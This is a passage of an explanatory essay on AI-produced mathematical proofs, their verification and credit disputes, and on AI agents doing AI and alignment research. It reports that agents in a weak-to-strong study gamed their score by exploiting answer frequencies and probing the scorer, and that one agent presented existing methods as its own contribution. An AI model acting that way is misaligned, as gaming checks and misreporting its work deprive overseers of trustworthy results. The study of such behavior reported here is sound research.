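Much of the strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that most researchers were using computer simulations to look for a blowup, while these two worked out a method that needs no computer. They add up infinitely many layers, each a flow that doesn't blow up. Martínez-Zoroa calls this an "infinite cascade". Terence Tao (2026) explains that each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction, which the slower motion beneath it amplifies until the correction dominates. By 2023, the pair had used the method to prove a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

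But the force in their proof was rough, so it didn't meet the conditions of the prize. Smooth layers can add up to something rough. For example, if layer k is a wave of height 1/2^k that goes up and down 4^k times per meter, the heights add up to a finite amount, but the slopes are proportional to 4^k/2^k = 2^k and grow without limit. For the sum to be smooth, the heights have to shrink faster than any power of the frequency grows. In a fluid, the layers must also stay strong enough to cause the blowup.

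Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked on this in his own time, overcame this obstacle for the Euler equations with a lot of help from language models. OpenAI's agents did so for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for the earlier work, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, calls Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba the heroes of the story.

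OpenAI's account shows how much people contributed to its result. After hearing a rumor on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, its researchers set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. They told some groups to prove that smooth flows last and others to find a blowup, so nobody had to guess which was true. About 100 agents first found a blowup for the Euler equations without external force in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at a time and finished about 88 hours after the start. The work on Navier–Stokes used some 130 billion tokens, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

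The result fits exploratory creativity best. Two people had introduced the approach and described the obstacles, and the agents took it further. That may have taken great ingenuity, and OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. But it's hard to judge how ingenious the new steps are until mathematicians understand them.

### Who deserves the credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, earlier than they had planned, because word of their progress had reached the company. They had kept drafts in Codex, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had used them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it. In its announcement, the company said it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.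 It has also said that an internal investigation found Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force.

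Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public statements. But even by OpenAI's account, a rumor led the company to try its new model on these problems. The rumor was partly false, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a Millennium problem, but it was still a hint in Gowers's sense, because it suggested that AI could make progress on problems this hard.

### What has been checked

OpenAI also released a version of its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones, so it catches errors that a tired referee could miss. People still have to check that the statement at the top of the file is the real problem, and that the code matches any written proof released with it.

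The Lean code and the written proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result don't match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found a lemma in the paper that claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. The code also often relies on stricter conditions than the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. The result is therefore probably right, but the software didn't check exactly the proof given in the paper.

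AI systems produced more major results that autumn. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about turning a needle in as little space as possible. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, is mathematically sound. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

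By late November, the checking of the main results stood as follows:

| Result | Who has checked it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Mathematicians, who also wrote a simpler proof | Nothing essential |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Lean's software | A written proof that matches the code, and Clay's verdict |
| Yang–Mills existence | Lean's software, and five physicists who compared the code's statement with the problem | The written proof, which OpenAI hasn't released |
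| Navier–Stokes without a force | Nobody outside the team | A file of numerical data |
| Riemann hypothesis | Two organizations that specialize in Lean | A written proof that people can follow |

Clay said on 11 September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

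### Would Yang–Mills and Riemann need new ideas?

The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Bałaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the prize problem, said that he saw no obvious obstacles in Bałaban's program, only great complexity, and that ten Bałabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the machine supplied a lot of skilled labor rather than a missing idea. The other half of the problem, about the masses of particles, has no such starting point, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

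The Riemann hypothesis is a better test. In March, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In Boden's terms, a new connection would be combinational creativity, and a new type of mathematics could well be transformational.

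It isn't yet clear whether the proof contains new ideas or combines known methods. Alpöge chose the approach and started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler part of mathematics. That proof depends on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations. He says Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied other crucial steps. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he doesn't yet fully understand its parts of the argument.

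The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code, but that length is a poor measure of its depth. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team compressed it to some 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had written a 900-page draft of a proof without AI. The draft still has gaps, but if he can fill them, it would show that the problem was within human reach too.

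Mathematicians don't seem to follow Sean Kelly's rule that a proof nobody can understand isn't a proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, is 98 or 99 percent certain that Alpöge's proof is correct. But Maynard said, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Another number theorist, Frank Calegari, thinks that having a proof and understanding it are now quite different, and that the work on the hypothesis can only now begin.

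### Solving problems and choosing them

Jack Clark has suggested that AI's successes in mathematics may be signs of creative intuition, or that they may show great power applied to questions that humans chose.

All the results above answer questions that people had asked, in most cases decades ago. OpenAI writes in its post on the unit distance problem that people choose the problems that matter. Daniel Litt, another author of the companion paper, says that a human mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas AI has produced its best independent work by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

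But Clark's two readings are compatible. Proving something difficult involves many smaller choices, and the unit distance model made some good ones, such as spending most of its effort on a disproof that few people would have attempted. In the Navier–Stokes project, people made more of these choices, dividing the agents between the possible answers and deciding which insights to pass on. These results hardly test whether a machine can choose its own questions, since nobody asked the machines to do that. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions and building theories too.

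Litt points out that some well-known problems have short, clever solutions that everyone had missed, either because specialists shared a wrong belief or because the solution needed ideas from a field they didn't know. He thinks such problems have been rare, but suspects we are about to discover quite a few more. AI is well suited to finding these solutions. If there are only a limited number of such problems, it may solve them quickly and then slow down at problems that need a new theory. If most open problems are like this, it could keep making progress for a very long time without one.

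### A stricter standard for machines?

Combining or extending known methods is not a good reason to dismiss these proofs, because few human proofs would be original by that standard. Erdős and Perelman are considered creative, and both built on earlier work. Erdős's 1946 construction applied old facts about sums of two squares to a question in geometry, which is the same sort of move that OpenAI's model made. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, completed a program that Richard Hamilton had begun.

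A fairer test is how experts would judge the same paper if a person had written it. Gowers says he would have recommended the unit distance proof without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal.

One good reason to be stricter with a machine is that a resemblance to earlier work is stronger evidence of borrowing in a model than in a person. Wood notes that when a human author doesn't cite earlier work with similar ideas, colleagues assume that the author didn't know about it and had the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a language model, which has in some sense seen all of the earlier work. The model's paper failed to cite several closely related results properly. The risk of borrowing is a reason to search the literature carefully before calling a machine's idea new, but not to deny that it is new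 if the search finds nothing.

### What would count as transformational

A machine would have been transformational in mathematics if it had introduced a concept or theory that others used on problems other than the one it was made for. Riemann did this in 1859, when he showed that the positions of the zeros of a certain function determine how far the number of primes differs from the expected number. He turned a question about counting into one about a function of complex numbers, and mathematicians have worked on it in those terms ever since. Guth and Katz did something similar on a smaller scale, because mathematicians solved many other problems with the tools they brought to Erdős's problem.

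By June, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) was trying to improve on the new bound from the unit distance proof, and *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026) cited the proof in work on a related question. These papers could draw on the model's new use of class field towers, but the towers themselves were decades old. The method also may not extend to many other problems. Sawin considered two neighboring ones, the number of different distances among points in a plane and unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both.

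Mathematicians are more likely to find a new concept in the Riemann proof, because it is so long and so few people have studied it. If they do, they will have to decide whether Claude invented the concept or they did while making sense of the code. Checking when it first appeared would help. If the original 17 million lines rely on the concept, it was there before anyone read them. A concept that appears only in a later, shorter proof would belong at least partly to whoever wrote that proof.

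## AI agents set to do AI research

A mathematician can give an AI system a fully stated question, and a proof either works or doesn't. AI research is less clearly defined, because researchers have to think of something worth trying and design an experiment that would show whether it works. When the results are disappointing, they have to decide whether to fix the idea or drop it. A machine that improved AI without human help would have to do all this too.

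### Good ideas on paper

The first large test covered only research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. These experts wrote new research ideas and reviewed a mix of human and machine ideas without knowing which were which. Reviewers rated the language model's ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible. The difference in novelty was statistically significant.

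The model had a lot of help choosing what to submit. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it worked inside a program that looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, threw out duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

Si and colleagues then tested whether the ideas were as good as they sounded. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from a model, and reviewers scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* gives the average changes in the scores, which ran from 1 to 10:

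| What reviewers rated | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone did the experiments, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective, giving them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. Afterward, the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' scored 4.78. The model had lost its lead, but the study doesn't show that the experts had better ideas, because the second difference is small enough to be due to chance.

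Part of the drop may come from the way the program chose the model's ideas. Anyone who picks the most promising of thousands of proposals just by reading them will choose some that are good and some that only read well, and experiments reveal the difference. The experts' ideas were not selected this way, so they were less likely to be overrated before testing. This fits Boden's view that judging ideas is the hard part. The models in these studies are old now, and newer ones may have better ideas, but a reviewer still can't tell from a proposal how the experiment will turn out.

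### Two unpublished papers

An AI agent can run experiments to test an idea, so it doesn't have to judge the idea by how it sounds. Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation to measure how well agents take advantage of this. They give an agent the central question from a good research paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to review what the agent produces. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months thinking about the question.

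Other groups have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but the results depend a good deal on luck. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a fresh committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in.

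The two test papers came from researchers who had submitted them to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's settings. The other was about an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the examples they were given. The alarm had to go off when accuracy fell, but not for harmless changes in the data.

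Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and aimed to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 of model credit, web access, and rented chips for its experiments. It could get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI tools and from another copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper. People stepped in to fix a software fault, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable final version.

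The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and dealt with nearly every technical fault themselves, so the engineering was not the problem. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

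A lack of initial ideas wasn't the main problem either. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ones. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, gave it 3 for originality because its approach seemed new, although it built mostly on earlier work. He also hadn't expected one of its results. Training a model on narrow examples of harmful advice can make it misbehave in general, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such a model did not.

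Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, was less impressed. He thought the alarm the agent recommended was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another. So this agent had presented existing work as its own contribution, though Nguyen praised how openly it described the paper's limitations.

Much of the failure came from what the agents did after their first ideas. The agent working on personality planned to compare three methods and to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring. It got some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six kinds of alarm and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then spent more than four days on a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind requested could work. Nguyen said that in his experience the signals the agent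 had tried don't work, but he called its general conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also responded badly to criticism. In fifteen rounds of review, the reviewing copy of the model never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents answered by adding caveats and making smaller claims, partly because the AI reviews mixed serious objections with minor ones and the agents gave them similar weight. Africa observed that his agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

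Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of creative problem solving, but some of their coauthors think the agents reasoned badly or got fixed on one approach. A defender of Marks could say that the agents ran out of ideas when the literature no longer helped. Finding a new approach after the obvious ones have failed is creative, and it may matter more than the first list of hypotheses. But the agents mostly didn't look for one. They rarely started fresh copies of themselves with no knowledge of the failed attempts, though they could have. That seems more like a bad habit than an inability, though two runs are too few to settle it.

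Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex. The model failed in most of the same ways as Claude. It did find a real dataset in which the data had changed, whereas Claude had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose.

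The study is limited to two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the study and read the results. The instructions also required a paper, with no option to report that the project had failed, which may have pushed the second agent toward its sweeping negative claim. These limits don't make it likely that the papers were good, since most of the AI reviews were negative too. But the study doesn't show how a newer model would do, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

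### Agents with a score to raise

Researchers working with Anthropic have had much better results from similar agents. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine agents that worked on a problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. A strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model that makes mistakes, and the aim is to train it so that it ends up much better than its teacher. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is

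performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is how well the student does after training on correct answers. With invented numbers, suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that gets 64.6 percent right has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that gets 79.4 percent right has recovered 0.97.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could read each other's findings, then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

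The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. The two researchers were adjusting existing methods, not trying to invent better ones. The agents could also have their answers scored any number of times, so part of their gain may have come from fitting the test. Results on other tasks are a fairer measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method, developed on data about chatbot answers, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse.

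One method also failed to give a clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, and they suspect they applied it too crudely. The failure is a reason for caution, but it is little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. In one set of problems, the most common answer was usually right, so an agent told the strong model to choose it and ignore the teacher. Other agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the cheats they found. The cheating was inventive in a way, but it shows that a system can raise a score without making the progress the score is supposed to measure.

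Some of the legitimate methods were unusual. One, which Wen and colleagues call "alien", checks whether the teacher's label for an example agrees with its labels for similar examples, with similarity measured from the strong model's internal representations. It then trains only on the half of the examples that do best on this and several other checks, and it scored 0.75. The individual checks use familiar statistical tools, so the method is probably best described as combinational creativity.

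### Ten kinds of bad behavior

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tried the approach on ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it. Each attempt trained a small model for about half an hour.

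The agents had to raise a score that combined three to five tests. The result for each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model's performance and a perfect one that the method closed, and the score was the geometric mean of these shares. A geometric mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on one test, 50 percent on another and none on the third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 43 percent. This kept the agents from concentrating on the easiest test.

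The agents found methods that worked on all ten problems. The methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw, and they still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training that makes a model safer can also make it less useful, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability. But their check could miss moderate damage. The chosen methods lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points.

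Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the problems. They produced 30 ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the top result of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while six people's ideas closed 20 percent on average. But the agents' best method did only about 20 percent better than the best human idea.

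Most of the agents' ideas were not very original. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same published technique, in which a model learns from those of its own answers that don't flatter the user. Shahhosseini and colleagues cite evidence that looking up related papers can make models' ideas less original, because models stay close to what they have just read. Yet reading the literature seems to have helped the agents. In a single trial without it, they closed 20.7 percent of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 29.4 percent with it.

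Chen and colleagues also made the agents more original by accepting only methods that a language model judged new enough. This raised the winning method's novelty rating from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas had averaged 36 and 41, respectively. In a separate audit, one model invented situations to provoke bad behavior and then judged the responses. The more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

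The last experiment comes closest to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten problems at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent in the audit. The released version, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent. So a weaker model can help train a stronger one, though here it improved the stronger model's behavior and not its abilities. Sonnet 5 had also optimized for this audit, so the 65 percent may overstate how well the early version behaves.

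### What separates the successes from the failures

The difference can't be due to the language model, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both the shadow evaluations and Chen and colleagues' main experiments.

The length of the projects doesn't explain much either, since the nine agents in the April study worked for five days, nearly as long as the ones whose papers the experts rejected. The length of each attempt matters more. When a method takes half an hour to train, an agent can check many times in two days whether it is on the right track.

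People chose the problem in every case, so this doesn't explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed. More detailed guidance had mixed effects. In the April study, Anthropic found that giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped a lot, because without one the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Even without one, the agents scored almost three times as high as the two researchers. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by human experts, and these runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had good starting points but didn't use them well.

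The best explanation is probably the score. An agent can see from it that one approach beats another, even without understanding why. On two of Chen and colleagues' ten problems, the agents began with one training method and switched to another once it did better. The shadow agents never changed direction in this way. They had reviews instead of scores, and a review that recommends rejection doesn't show which other approach would do better.

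However, Chen and colleagues' agents also began each attempt in a fresh session with notes on what they had already tried, whereas the shadow agents gradually lost track of their instructions. Chen and colleagues ran five agents that learned from each other's results. In another single trial on sycophancy, preventing this reduced the share of the gap they closed from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Better organization might therefore have helped the shadow agents even without a score.

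The question about the alarm would test this well. Researchers could collect tables with harmful and harmless changes to their data, and score each alarm on how well it distinguished the two. If the same agent succeeded with this score and failed without it, the score would probably be the reason. But somebody would first have to build the test, and Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

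### Research taste or many attempts

Researchers use "taste" for the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and knowing when to give one up. Wen and colleagues question whether machines need it. They point out that an elegant-sounding method can do worse than a simple one, and that agents that try enough different ideas may find what a person with good taste would have found.

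This depends on how many attempts they can afford. In an example with invented numbers, an agent without taste has a 2 percent chance of success with each idea, and a good researcher has a 20 percent chance:

| Number of attempts | Agent without taste | Researcher with taste |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 67% |
| 150 | 95% | Almost 100% |

If each attempt takes half an hour on one chip, the agent can make 150 of them and taste hardly matters. But nobody can afford to train a leading language model 150 times, so the researcher is far more likely to succeed at that task. The example also assumes that an agent can recognize a successful attempt, which the agents in the shadow evaluations could not reliably do.

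Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, describes an attempt to measure taste more directly. The company picked out 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the record up to the detour and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, won 64 percent.

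The models beat people in cases chosen because the people had gone wrong, which doesn't show that the models have better judgment overall. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If a model generally won 64 percent of the time against poor choices and 20 percent against strong ones, more than about two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be poor for it to come out ahead overall, and Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that.

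The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. With 129 cases, though, each figure has a margin of error of around 8 or 9 percentage points. The test also covers only single steps, so a model could be good at suggesting the next experiment and still fail to detect, after four days, that the whole project is not working.

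### What the companies say about their own research

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

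Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, counting a task as a success if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic's example of an open-ended task is finding out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude solved that in about two hours, which was impressive, but everyone could tell whether the jobs had stopped crashing. The figure is therefore compatible with the poor results of the shadow evaluations, where it was much less clear what a solution would look like.

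OpenAI made a similar claim in July 2026, when it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page report on the GPT-5.6 models doesn't mention this, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work people did.

Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, and says people remain better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end. One of its employees described a division of labor in which "humans have ideas" and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. This may understate the models' role, since the agents in the April study designed all their own experiments, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

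## How AI has advanced so far, and whether self-improvement needs new ideas

If people supply the ideas and machines do everything else, the pace of AI research depends partly on how many ideas it needs. Jack Clark thinks it needs very few. In his May 2026 essay *Import AI 455*, he says AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity.

He describes a cycle in which researchers take a system that works well and scale up some part of it, such as the data or computing power, until something breaks. They find an engineering fix and scale it up again. Much of their other work is repeating earlier experiments with different settings. Occasionally, someone has an idea that changes the field. His examples are the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and the mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few parts of a network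 process each piece of text.

His argument can be put in three steps:

1. Most progress in AI comes from making systems bigger and repairing what breaks.
2. AI systems are already good at this kind of work.
3. So AI systems could keep improving AI without radical new ideas, though more slowly than with them.

For the second step he cites a test that Anthropic gives each of its new models. The model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, so nobody should expect real training runs to speed up 52 times. Agents did worse on PostTrainBench, where they train small models to do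 well on various benchmarks. The best agents scored between 25 and 28 percent, while the versions that human experts trained scored 51 percent.

Anthropic made much the same argument in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. The essay adds that even if Claude never develops good research taste, people could spend most of their time choosing directions and leave the rest of the work to Claude. It estimates that choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. Clark wrote this essay too, with Marina Favaro, so it is not an independent opinion.

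Clark and Anthropic both admit doubts in their essays. Clark says that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas and that it isn't clear how much of AI research, as opposed to engineering, it can automate. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgment needed to choose good problems. In one scenario, which Anthropic considers unlikely, more data and computing power never produce this judgment, and AI stalls until somebody has a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer.

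Clark sounded more doubtful in *Import AI 467*, after experts rejected two papers by AI agents in the shadow evaluations. He called the result a "somewhat bearish signal" for anyone expecting recursive self-improvement soon, and suggested that "rote, formulaic thinking" might keep today's systems from being good researchers. But in the same issue he was impressed that an OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, and he thought AI might be getting close to asking good questions of its own.

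The first step of the argument needs the most scrutiny, because it can be about how researchers spend their time or about what produces the improvement. Researchers may spend most of their time on scaling and repairs, but it doesn't follow that this work produces most of the improvement. A field could spend 99 percent of its effort on repairs and still owe most of its progress to one idea.

### Computing power, algorithms and data

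Researchers have tried to work out how much of the improvement in AI came from more computing power and how much from better algorithms. The two are hard to separate because each can make the other more useful. One solution is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors.

Suppose more computing power alone would raise a system's score by 20 points, better algorithms alone by 10, and both together by 40. Computing power adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, for an average of 25. Algorithms add 10 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, for an average of 15. Computing power would therefore get 62.5 percent of the credit and algorithms 37.5 percent, although 10 of the 40 points required both.

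*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied this method to programs that recognize images. Better algorithms accounted for about 71 percent of the improvement from AlexNet, an early success, to ResNeXt-101, a later network, but only 25 percent of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the still later BiT-L. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in those models to computing power and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

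These figures support Clark, since buying more chips takes money and engineering but no new ideas about AI. Designing better chips may well take new ideas, but AI companies can buy the results. The figures also give reason to doubt that self-improvement will happen entirely in software, because software doesn't gain chips by rewriting itself.

Researchers usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean any reduction in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, including reductions that come from better data. Anson Ho, the lead author of the study of language models, now thinks that much of the reduction came from better data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, he guesses that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, but he would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 50.

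Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and compared how well the models answered questions. Newer data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, while newer models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. The 2025 collection came from far more of the web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the pages that would help a model most.

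Finding better ways to filter text takes some ingenuity, but they are easy to test by training a small model on the filtered text. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could probably do much of this work by trial and error. But they caution that most of their text collections draw on the same stock of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed stock only so much. They also think the main benefit of better models was that training still worked at enormous sizes, which an experiment on small models can't show.

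### One idea against many small ones

Everything Patel and Han tested came after the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. Before that, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. When a transformer processes a word, it can use all the words before it directly.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient. Ho and colleagues had estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of them saved less than a factor of 2. Multiplying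 the separate savings, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM.

The missing efficiency seems to come from scale. When the researchers trained larger models, the transformer's advantage grew. It was 7.9 at an easy level of performance and 29 at a harder one. If the trend continued up to the amount of computing that notable models used in 2023, the gains would break down like this:

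| Source of the gain | Reduction in computing needed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

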